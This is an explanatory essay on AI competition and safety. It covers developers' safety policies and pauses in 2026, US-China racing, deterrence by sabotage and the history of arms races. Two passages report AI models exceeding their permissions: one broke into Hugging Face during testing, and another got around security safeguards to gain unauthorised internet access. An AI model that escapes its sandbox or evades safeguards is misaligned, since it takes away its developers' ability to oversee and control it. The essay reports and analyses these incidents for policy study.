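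The policy now contains two lists, one of protections Anthropic plans to have whatever its rivals do, and one of protections it thinks the whole industry needs. For models that could help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic expects to meet both. The lists differ more for models that could automate AI research. Anthropic thinks a developer of such models should be able to argue convincingly that even attackers backed by leading states couldn't cause a catastrophe by stealing them. Anthropic itself plans to complete ambitious research projects on security, keep logs of all critical development work and test its models' alignment. These steps may lead to the stronger standard, but Anthropic doesn't promise to reach it alone.

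An appendix sets out when rivals' conduct would oblige Anthropic to do more. The first two rows of the table apply only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate AI research. The appendix leaves open the case in the last row.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Does it promise to delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | A strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, while it has a significant lead |
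| All close rivals have strong safety measures | To reduce risk at least as much as they do | Yes, until it does |
| A rival adopts a much better protection that Anthropic could match at similar cost | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |
| A close rival has weak safety measures | Nothing specific | No, but it would "strongly consider" a pause |

In the first case, Anthropic is like the leader in Armstrong's model whose lead is large enough for complete safety. In the second, it acts as a player should in an assurance game, holding back if everyone else does. The models predict the most danger in the last case, where a rival is close and careless, and Anthropic does not commit to a particular response there. It also acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell which case it is in.

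These promises may soon matter. The policy's threshold for automated research is met if models could replace Anthropic's whole research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI has probably helped to double the pace of progress. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". If Anthropic is about to build a highly capable model, its duty to delay depends on what it believes about its rivals.

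### Weaker safeguards with other explanations

Companies also loosen safety rules without mentioning rivals. In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between required comprehensive tests from three months of accumulated improvements to six. It said the shorter interval had forced teams to test often instead of thoroughly. In May 2025 it narrowed one of its security standards, which no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as employees able to steal a model. It said the main dangers at that level came from users getting around the safeguards and from the AI itself, more than from theft. Both explanations are plausible, but both changes also made the policy easier to comply with, so we can't tell whether a company without competitors would have made them.

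The same problem arises with OpenAI's most serious lapse of 2026. During testing, an unreleased model broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI was not running its new monitoring system on that model. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). That is a misjudgement rather than a deliberate trade of safety for speed. Still, the monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power a job needs, which gives a company in a hurry a reason to believe that a model is too weak to need it.

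Rivalry affected how much Anthropic let outsiders publish. The research organisation METR studied confidential data on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic told METR it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

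This makes METR's conclusions harder for anyone else to check, which matters because METR and Anthropic don't always agree. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A developer with no commercial interest might have removed some of the same evidence, since publishing methods that speed up AI research would also speed up the race. Only someone who has seen the missing evidence can judge how much was removed for safety and how much to protect Anthropic's lead.

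### Companies that slowed down anyway

If competition left developers no choice, none of them would slow down alone. OpenAI and Anthropic both did in 2026.

Constantin reports that in August OpenAI paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning (training by reward) on models it was preparing for release, and put its largest training run on hold. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI cites the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities. The company also made the costly new monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs. In September it paused training of its most powerful models again, after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*).

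OpenAI slowed down both times after learning something alarming about its own systems. This fits Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, in which a leader slows down alone if it thinks the hazard is high enough. But the incidents could have damaged OpenAI's reputation, so the pauses don't prove that it was considering the danger to others.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model until at least January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Lotz reports that Amodei called the decision proactive and said no security incident had prompted it. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable.

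Anthropic had earlier played down the value of acting alone. Downes (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a commentary on Amodei's September essay, quotes the company's view that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider public debate that was needed. Anthropic's November delay was too short to test that view. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports estimates from a model by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose scenario Gan used. In the model, a six-week delay to pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

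The 14-day wait could achieve more, because it would apply to each new frontier model and interrupt the process in which one model helps build the next. The group estimates that keeping it in force throughout the period of rapid AI progress would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei has proposed a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days, which the group expects would delay these milestones by about two months and by three and a half to five months, respectively. These estimated delays are all medians of very wide ranges. Anthropic has so far adopted the 14-day wait only as an experiment.

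Investors didn't seem to mind the delay. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares were up about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and investors may have concluded that the delay was too short for Anthropic to lose its position. Lotz reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have both acknowledged that slowing down puts a company at a competitive disadvantage. Their pauses show that some caution is still possible despite competition, but none was long enough to show whether a developer would let a rival overtake it for the sake of safety.

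### A race to the top

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei writes that a commercial race to the bottom can make the risks of AI "more acute". But he thinks companies can also compete on safety, in what he calls a "race to the top", where a careful leader prompts its rivals to adopt better practices.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) describes three ways one developer's safety work can affect the rest of the industry. Other companies can copy safety methods once a developer publishes them. Responsible practices attract talented staff, which pushes competitors to match those practices. Published risk analyses help the public oversee the whole industry.

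Amodei's main example is hiring. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice there, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few candidates have done so, he writes, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. He reports that a similar effect sometimes occurs with customers and the media.

The mechanism is plausible, because AI companies compete hard for researchers and many researchers care about safety. But the evidence is Amodei's own account, and he doesn't name the practices or the companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but points out that candidates may praise a practice to help themselves get hired at Anthropic. Rivals would then overestimate how much the practice matters to recruits.

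The use of outside evaluators offers a better test, because the dates are public. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting a team of outside evaluators with roughly the same access as employees. On 16 November OpenAI announced a similar scheme with METR and three other organisations, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. This order is consistent with a race to the top, but OpenAI might have brought in evaluators even if Anthropic hadn't, because it had just had two serious incidents of its own and September's White House accord also encouraged such steps.

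Copying a rival's practice helps only if the practice works. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that these evaluators can be independent. Government supervisors also work alongside bank staff, but the law requires banks to have them. Evaluators at an AI company who are paid a fraction of what its staff earn may end up applying for jobs there. Karpf also argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, that Anthropic can revise them when they get in its way, and that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares to the public.

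A leading company can also lower its rivals' safety standards, because rivals that copy its new safeguards may also copy its reasons for abandoning old ones. After Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, Mowshowitz described outsiders asking why any other company should make such a commitment if Anthropic couldn't.

The most fundamental objection is that the strategy speeds up the race. Amodei acknowledges that it works better for the company in front, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". To stay in front, Anthropic has to keep building more capable models, and its rivals have to hurry to keep up. Amodei replies that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz thinks it has done so in some cases but not others. He also considers even Anthropic's standards far too low, so he sees little benefit in getting other companies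 to meet them while speeding up the race to superintelligence.

Amodei concedes that a company in second place can also push others to raise their safety standards, though less strongly. The case for leading therefore holds only if the extra influence of first place reduces the danger by more than the extra speed increases it. A company in second place with the same safety practices could still attract recruits and publish its methods, and it would put less pressure on everyone else to hurry.

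## How do races between states start, and could the loser attack?

No authority protects states from one another, so each has to protect itself, and the steps it takes often make other states less safe. This is the security dilemma, which the political scientist Robert Jervis analysed in *Cooperation under the security dilemma* (1978).

Suppose a state builds missiles because it fears an attack. Its neighbour can't be sure that the missiles are only for defence, so it builds some too, and the first state concludes that it was right to be afraid. Jervis called this the spiral model. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* explains that this spiral can make even states that want only security compete.

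Jervis argues that the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether attacking is easier than defending, and on whether states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. It is mildest when defence is easier and states can tell the weapons apart, because a state can then protect itself without alarming others.

AI does badly on the second test. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that AI's civilian and military uses often work in the same way. A model that finds flaws in software can help a hospital repair its systems or help an army break into them. Analysts disagree about whether AI will favour attackers.

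A state AI race could start when one country's leaders come to believe that AI will decide which state dominates the others. They don't know how far their rival has got or what it intends. Preparing for a threat that doesn't exist would waste money, but ignoring a real one could lose them their independence, so they plan for the worst. They pay for data centres, restrict exports and promise to win, and the rival's leaders take this as confirmation of their own fears.

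Worst-case planning can start a race even when states would need very little trust in each other to hold back, as in Katzke and Futerman's assurance game. Planners who assume the worst treat the chance that their rival will hold back as zero, so they race.

Companies as well as governments can make moves that alarm a rival state. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research on how Chinese military analysts reacted to AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind system that played the board game Go better than any human. The analysts treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. A company that only means to outdo its competitors may therefore start a spiral between governments.

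### Can talk of a race create one?

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that talk of an AI race is dangerous even if nobody is racing yet. People who believe they are in a race tend to see deliberation as delay and cooperation with the other side as weakness. The other side also hears this talk, and may start racing because it thinks its rival already has.

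Ó hÉigeartaigh has since made a stronger claim, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues add that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which know more about AI than the public does and benefit from favourable policies. In August 2026, for instance, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, stressed the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

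The lobbying doesn't show that the threat is imaginary, because people with a stake in a claim can still be right. No one has shown that American talk has changed Chinese policy, either. Rendall and colleagues say only that China may feel compelled to race if the story becomes widely accepted. The spiral model makes this plausible. It also suggests that a country could not easily tell afterwards whether its warnings had been correct or had caused what they warned of.

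### Are the United States and China racing, and for what?

American officials talk as if they were racing. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's top recommendation in 2024 was a Manhattan Project-style programme, as AI Frontiers notes in *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security*. The White House called its 2025 AI strategy *Winning the Race*. According to Rendall and colleagues, the Trump administration's stated goal is "global AI dominance", a phrase broad enough to cover chip sales, military power or superintelligence.

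In December 2024, Katzke and Futerman thought the commission's view had not yet influenced military or industrial policy much. Most American policymakers wanted a general technological advantage over China, which doesn't require a race to superintelligence.

Export controls on advanced chips are better evidence of racing than slogans are, because they slow a rival down. But the United States has repeatedly loosened them, for example by letting Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that the government has not consistently tried to race. It may also have been competing to make the world depend on American chips, which would give it a reason to sell them to China even if doing so helped China in a race to superintelligence.

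*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) compares the competition to an athletic contest with several events. A state that leads in the most capable models could still fall behind in using AI in its economy or armed forces. The safety risks also differ between events, since hurrying to install existing models in factories is much less likely to end in a loss of control than hurrying to train models that can improve themselves.

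Mazarr writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that most reports on Chinese officials describe them as expecting a gradual competition. In these reports, the officials consider the spread and application of AI as important as the power of the best model, and they hope that freely available Chinese models will win influence abroad. Rendall and colleagues likewise find little public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They also cite the lack of the secrecy and tight technology controls that surrounded the nuclear arms race.

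RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, by contrast, says that Washington and Beijing both see AI leadership as a strategic imperative and that leading companies in both countries are racing to AGI. Alibaba's spending on its superintelligence roadmap supports the claim about companies, but it doesn't show what the Chinese government wants, because Alibaba can use the same data centres to serve ordinary customers.

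On this evidence, the two states are competing hard in AI, and some companies in both are trying to build AGI. The evidence that the Chinese state is racing to superintelligence is much weaker. It could still be true, since a government might well keep such a programme secret.

Some scholars also object to the term "arms race". In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Paul Scharre argued that military spending on AI was too small to meet the standard definition, which requires rivals to build up their forces unusually fast. He regarded AI as a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile. But he worried that armed forces would rush untested systems into service for fear of falling behind.

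### The case for racing

The strongest advocates of an American race to superintelligence accept that it is dangerous, but think it would be worse to let an authoritarian government build it first. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that superintelligence would give its owners complete dominance over everyone else. That same year, Amodei called for a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". On this view, a democratic lead deters attacks and prevents a dictatorship from making its rule permanent.

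Aschenbrenner also argued that racing could make AI safer, because a country far ahead could spend part of its lead on safety work at the most dangerous moment and then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Armstrong's model supports the first part of this argument, since in it a large enough lead allows complete safety.

Katzke and Futerman, who oppose racing, give a numerical example of why a state might do it. In their example, the United States is about to develop superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will develop it, which it considers just as bad. A government that cares most about its own survival will therefore choose the 10 percent risk.

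The case for racing in this example depends on three probabilities. If China were less than 10 percent likely to go ahead when the United States held back, restraint would be the better choice. If losing the race is as bad as losing control, the chance of a good outcome from racing is 0.9 times the chance of winning, so racing is better only if the United States has more than an 89 percent chance of winning. Even if it were certain to win, it should hold back if the race had more than an 11 percent chance of provoking a ruinous war.

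The lead also has to last until it is needed, so rivals must not steal the technology. The government must also be willing to use the lead to improve safety. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration would do this, because they say it has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what its makers intended.

Sarah Kreps, another contributor to the 2025 collection, makes a different argument for speed. She thinks the most dangerous time is the period before AGI arrives, when states know little about each other's abilities and can easily misjudge them. In her view, a faster and more open race would shorten that period and make each state's abilities clearer to everyone. Miles Brundage, in the same collection, replies that speed is itself the danger, because it leads companies and countries to neglect safety and security. Kreps's argument also depends on the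 race being open. Racing states have strong reasons to keep secrets, so they could easily speed up without learning more about each other's abilities.

### Why a losing state might attack

Aschenbrenner's plan also assumes that China would let the United States win. A state that expects to fall behind permanently might prefer a preventive attack to stop its rival from gaining a decisive advantage.

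The leader could promise never to use its advantage to destroy the other state's independence, which Patell and Guest call "trampling". But the promise would have to hold when nobody could punish the leader for breaking it. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Robert Powell, whom Patell and Guest cite, showed that it can cause a war even between states that know everything about each other's strength and aims.

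In a simple example, two states share benefits worth 1 a year. If the trailing state attacks now, it has an even chance of winning everything but suffers war damage equivalent to losing 0.1 a year from then on, so attacking is worth 0.4 a year. If it waits, the leader will be able to take everything from next year. The leader can't make a believable promise to share in later years, so the most it can offer for peace is all of this year's benefits. If the trailing state values each year's benefits 10 percent less than the previous year's, that offer is worth the same as 0.1 a year for ever. The trailing state therefore attacks, although both states would be better off if they could agree to keep sharing equally.

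War between nuclear powers would be far more destructive. If the damage to the trailing state rises from 0.1 to 0.45 a year, attacking is worth only 0.05 and the state accepts the leader's offer. An attack then makes sense only if the trailing state thinks it can keep the war small.

Uncertainty can also make an attack less likely. Patell and Guest point out that a trailing state may doubt whether AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, whether the United States is about to get one, and whether it would want to trample others. If the state thinks each of these is 50 percent likely, given that the earlier ones are true, the chance of being trampled is 12.5 percent. If it keeps half the benefits when the leader leaves it alone and gets nothing otherwise, waiting is worth about 0.44 a year in the long run, slightly more than the 0.4 from the less damaging war. It would attack only if the chance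 of being trampled rose above 20 percent. A leader may therefore be able to prevent an attack even if the trailing state only partly believes its promises to leave it alone.

Even making a credible promise may be hard. A state can make a promise more credible by, for instance, making it in public, so that breaking it would damage the state's reputation. But a state that could dominate the world might care very little about its reputation. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States gained from it. Leaders and their aims also change, so a rival that trusts the current president may not trust the next one.

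Patell and Guest therefore also consider ways to make trampling difficult or impossible, such as writing respect for other states' sovereignty into the specifications that govern how American AI systems behave, or using hardware that prevents AI from having certain capabilities. They conclude that a promise of restraint is hard to make credible if everyone is certain that the United States will gain overwhelming power, and easier if rivals have realistic doubts. The promise may also only need to last until the rival catches up.

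### How likely is an attack?

The danger depends heavily on nuclear weapons. If superintelligence can't stop a nuclear-armed state from retaliating, that state can fall far behind in AI and still deter an invasion.

In the 2025 collection, James Fearon thinks nuclear deterrence would survive. An attacker would have to destroy almost all of its enemy's weapons at once, with a plan it could never test under real conditions. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, keep its command systems off networks and find other ways to deliver a bomb. Fearon worries more that AGI would help small groups make biological or chemical weapons. Rendall and colleagues are less sure that anyone can predict what a superintelligence could do. They cite a comparison to gorillas trying to work out how humans might defeat them.

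But leaders act on what they believe, as Karl Mueller points out in the same collection, so a state might attack to prevent an advantage that its rival was never going to gain. Rendall and colleagues expect many leaders to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction for now. They find it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless, but think this could change if one side's AI systems were visibly improving themselves very quickly.

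Katzke and Futerman think a rival might then try a limited cyber or conventional attack on data centres or chip factories. Such an attack may seem less likely to provoke nuclear retaliation, and so more tempting. Trailing teams have sometimes launched attacks in role-play exercises, as a later section describes.

Burdette and Demelash, at the American research organisation RAND, have studied the question most directly. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* identifies the conditions that push states towards a preventive attack and applies them to AGI. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, considers three scenarios and finds a low probability of war in all of them. It also finds that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's, so the winner of the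 race could be more dangerous than the loser. One possible reason is that a state with AGI would know what it stood to lose and might expect an easy victory.

These are judgements about a situation that has never occurred, and they depend on what leaders believe. The newsletter Import AI (2025) argues that governments that understand how powerful AI could become are better able to prepare for it, but also have more reason to attack a rival that is building it.

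### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025 that states could use the threat of attack to prevent a race. If one state tried to reach superintelligence alone, a rival would sabotage its project. Since both would know this, neither would try. They called the arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

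The rival would start with minor sabotage, such as covertly spoiling a training run. If the project continued, the rival could move on to open cyberattacks and finally to physical attacks on data centres. Each step would warn the other side that a harsher one could follow. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that states will be tempted to sabotage each other's projects whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. They want governments to agree on the steps and thresholds in advance, so that an attack is less likely to come as a surprise.

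Critics doubt that the threat would work. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, compare it with nuclear deterrence and find that it lacks, or may lack, most of the features that make nuclear deterrence effective. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, also criticise the proposal. The table pairs the main objections with replies from Hendrycks and Khoja.

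| Objection | Reply |
|---|---|
| AI improves gradually, so no single event tells a state when to act. | Fully automated AI research is a clear enough threshold, and some vagueness can help to deter. |
| States may not be able to see a rival's project or judge how dangerous it is. | Huge data centres are hard to hide, and inspections could reveal more. |
| A state may not know who attacked it. | The risk of sabotage discourages a project even if nobody can identify the saboteur. |
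| The victim could rebuild its data centres or move its training elsewhere. | Weak security and fragile chip supply chains give a saboteur many ways to cause long delays. |
| Giving up a project costs a state as much as losing it to sabotage. | The threat still forces the state to spend on protection and favours less risky methods. |

The last objection is serious. If sabotage succeeds 90 percent of the time and the victim loses only its project, a state that races still has a 10 percent chance of winning, while one that gives up has none. Apart from the money spent, racing is still the better choice. To deter a determined state, sabotage has to threaten more than the project, and the obvious further threat is war.

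The threat of war also deters a state considering sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US nuclear posture left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Mazarr adds that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without using nuclear weapons.

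The proposed threshold is also less clear than Hendrycks and Khoja suggest. Anthropic has been uncertain whether its own models meet its threshold for automated research, and METR has sometimes disagreed with its judgements. A foreign intelligence service would have to make a similar judgement from outside, and a mistake might start a war.

The losing state would also have to act in time. Hendrycks and Khoja expect automated research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time for several rounds of warnings. One of their critics thinks it could take days or weeks. A state with less time would be more tempted to attack before it was sure. Mazarr and his colleagues fear "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

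*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says a stable arrangement requires each side to be able to see and sabotage the other's projects. Better protection can therefore make the arrangement less stable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if projects became immune to covert sabotage and cyberattacks, missiles would be the only threat left. They otherwise favour deterrence because it makes both sides slow down.

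Mazarr recommends nearly the opposite of MAIM. He wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and to disperse and protect their systems so that an attack would achieve little. Each would also keep up in AI development and prepare its society for accidents and misuse. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also put resilience ahead of winning the race or slowing it down.

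The two approaches disagree about whether data centres should be easy to attack, and which is right depends on how AI develops. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, unevenly across fields, so that no state faces sudden defeat. If he is right, protecting data centres removes a target without threatening anyone. But if a single leap could give one state a decisive lead, a rival would see a well-protected project as a bid for domination that it had to stop immediately.

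### A race that defeats itself

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman accept the two main assumptions behind the case for racing but argue that they are reasons not to race. The assumptions are that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and act rationally to survive. If both are true, a state's rival has a reason to attack before that state builds superintelligence.

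They see three ways to avoid this. The rival might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then it wouldn't be racing and the leader wouldn't need to beat it. The leader might keep its project secret, which is unlikely given the energy, chips and people involved. Or the rival might think it could still win, but then the race is close and the leader doesn't have the large lead that was supposed to give it time to work on safety.

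Theft creates a similar problem. The United States can't keep its lead if China can steal its models, but preventing theft gives China more reason to attack.

The same assumptions also imply a greater danger of losing control of the AI. Slow progress would give other states time to catch up or intervene, so a decisive advantage probably requires a sudden leap in capability. A sudden leap leaves researchers little time to learn to control the new system, which by assumption could defeat the armies of the great powers. The few people in charge of such a system could also overthrow the democracy that the project was meant to protect.

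A racing state therefore has to avoid a war, keep control of its AI and preserve its own political system. If it had an 80 percent chance of success at each stage, its chance of getting through all three would be 51 percent.

This argument is a strong reply to anyone who wants to race because the winner would dominate the world. It is weaker against someone who expects AI to bring a large but ordinary economic or military advantage, because a rival would have less reason to start a war over that. It also shows only that joint restraint is better than a race. In the example with the 10 and 20 percent risks, the United States still does better to go ahead if it can't influence what China does. Katzke and Futerman answer that the two states can check on each other, and that the checks need not be perfect when both have so much to lose. Root (2026) also finds, in *Equilibrium Strategies on the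 Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, that shared catastrophic risks could create conditions for cooperation.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, which Rendall and colleagues published in October 2026, doesn't assume that states are well informed. The triple risk is that the United States could lose the race, provoke a war or lose control of its own AI. War could also start without a planned attack. A race could encourage states, especially weaker ones that fear they would have no time to respond, to let AI make decisions about launching nuclear weapons. It could also worsen a crisis over Taiwan, where manufacturers make a large share of the world's advanced chips.

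Rendall and colleagues acknowledge that governments that don't believe in superintelligence are less likely to start a war to prevent it. But these governments are also less likely to guard against losing control of it. If evidence later convinced them of the danger, they might become both more careful with their own projects and more afraid of their rival's.

Rendall and colleagues recommend safety research, which any state can do without waiting for an agreement. No country benefits if a rival loses control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share what it learns. The United States similarly told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing would also signal that a state was not trying to win however great the danger. But Stafford and colleagues found that a partial improvement in safety can encourage states to use a technology they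 had been too frightened to use.

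## What do past arms races show?

No state has fought a war over AI, so the arguments in the previous section rest on theory and guesses about the future. But states have raced to build battleships, atomic bombs and missiles, and those races provide some evidence about war, accidents and whether rivals can agree to stop.

### How arming can feed on itself

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist who served in an ambulance unit in the First World War, devised the best-known model of an arms race. Two countries have armaments $x$ and $y$, which change over time according to

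$$\frac{dx}{dt} = ky - \alpha x + g, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = lx - \beta y + h.$$

Each country builds arms faster the more its rival has, and $k$ and $l$ measure how strongly each reacts. The burden of its own arms slows each country down, at rates $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The constants $g$ and $h$ stand for grievances, and are negative if a country is content with its rival.

Suppose the two countries are alike and each has a grievance of 10. If $k = 1$ and $\alpha = 2$, both settle at 10 units of arms. They build more below that level, and the burden makes them cut back above it. If instead $k = 2$ and $\alpha = 1$, they never settle. Each adds arms at a rate of 20 units a year when both have 10, and 30 units a year when both have 20. In general, the balance is unstable if $kl > \alpha\beta$, which means the countries react to each other more strongly than the burden restrains them.

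Contented countries can race too. Suppose $k$ is still 2 and $\alpha$ is still 1, but both grievances are $-10$, meaning that neither country has anything against the other. Both disarm if each has 9 units, but both arm without limit if each has 11. *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* quotes Richardson's view that much of what people blame as aggression "is really only defensiveness", which is also the idea behind the security dilemma.

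Richardson tested the model on the years before the First World War, with France and Russia on one side and Germany and Austria-Hungary on the other. Their combined defence budgets rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. He found that each year's rise was close to 0.73 times the amount by which the total exceeded £195 million. For the last year, this formula gives a rise of £50 million, matching the actual rise. He took £195 million to be the spending that trade and goodwill between the alliances could offset, so spending in 1909 was only just above the level at which a race would start.

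The fit is very good, but it is based on only four data points. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, points out that budgets could grow in the same way if each country's arms industry lobbied for more, even if neither country reacted to the other. Richardson himself described his equations as "what people would do if they did not stop to think". Statisticians have since looked for stable equations of this kind in other countries' budgets and found little evidence of them. India's and Pakistan's budgets seemed to fit from 1962 until about 1997, but the pattern broke down around the time both countries became nuclear powers.

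### Do arms races lead to war?

In Richardson's equations, armaments in an unstable race keep growing. The equations don't include war, and the growth could equally well end in bankruptcy. To find out whether races end in war, researchers have to compare disputes that followed an arms race with disputes that didn't.

Michael Wallace published the first well-known comparison in 1979. His result seemed conclusive, but Paul Diehl could not reproduce it in 1983. Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, then tried several measures of arms races on several sets of disputes. The table shows one of her tests, which used Diehl's measure.

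| | Disputes after an arms race that became wars | Other disputes that became wars |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |

Wallace's measure multiplied the two sides' rates of military growth, so a very fast build-up by one side alone could count as a race. He also split each world war into many pairs of enemies and counted each pair separately, which supplied most of his evidence. When Diehl corrected for both problems, the remaining difference was small enough to be due to chance. Sample found a link between arms races and war whichever measure or set of disputes she used, and removing the contested world war pairs changed her results little. Arms races are therefore linked to war, but much more weakly than Wallace thought.

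All three studies began with disputes that had already broken out. If arming often deters rivals from starting a dispute, the studies miss those successes and make arms races look more dangerous than they are. *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles* (Gibler, Rider and Hutchison, 2005) addressed this by identifying arms races between rival states from 1816 to 1993 whether or not a dispute followed. It found that arms races made both disputes and wars more likely, with no sign of deterrence. In a provisional count of 2,324 later-coded confrontations between rivals, 20 of the 95 that followed a mutual build-up became wars (21 percent), compared with 180 of the other 2,229 (8 percent), which is similar to Sample's finding.

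A link of this size could appear even if arming had no effect on war. Suppose bitter enemies have 100 disputes, 80 of them after an arms race, and 30 percent become wars whether or not the two sides have armed. Milder rivals have 400 disputes, 20 of them after an arms race, and 5 percent become wars, again regardless of arming. Overall, 25 percent of the disputes after an arms race become wars, compared with about 6 percent of the others. The gap arises because hostility makes both arming and war more likely.

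*Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate* (Crescenzi and Diehl, 1998) called for tests of whether the link between arms races and war was direct, indirect or spurious, with shared hostility causing both. Gibler and colleagues still found a link when they used a statistical model meant to account for that hostility. But hostility is hard to measure, and researchers still disagree about whether arms races cause wars or are only a symptom of the quarrels that do.

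An arms race is therefore a warning sign of war but a poor predictor of it. In Sample's test, about three quarters of the disputes that followed an arms race did not become wars, and more than half of the wars had no arms race before them. Most of these cases also predate nuclear weapons, which may make an arms race less likely to end in war.

### Racing a rival who has stopped

The Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb, began as a race against Germany. American fears peaked in mid-1942, according to *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* (Wellerstein, 2015). That June the physicist Arthur Compton warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they should be dropping atomic bombs in 1943. He had no intelligence to support this. He reasonably assumed that German scientists were as capable as American ones, but wrongly assumed that they would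 also decide to build a bomb. At about the time the United States began a full effort to produce one, Germany decided that a bomb would cost too much and that nobody else was likely to succeed either.

British intelligence had concluded by the end of 1943 that the German atomic programme was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that the Allies could not accept this as final while any definite possibility remained. In November 1944 Samuel Goudsmit, scientific head of an Allied mission that followed the troops into Europe, found documents in Strasbourg that settled the question for most people. According to the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*, Goudsmit later wrote that the documents were "irrefutable" and that he had them eight months before the first American bomb test. Groves was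 apparently not fully convinced until spring 1945.

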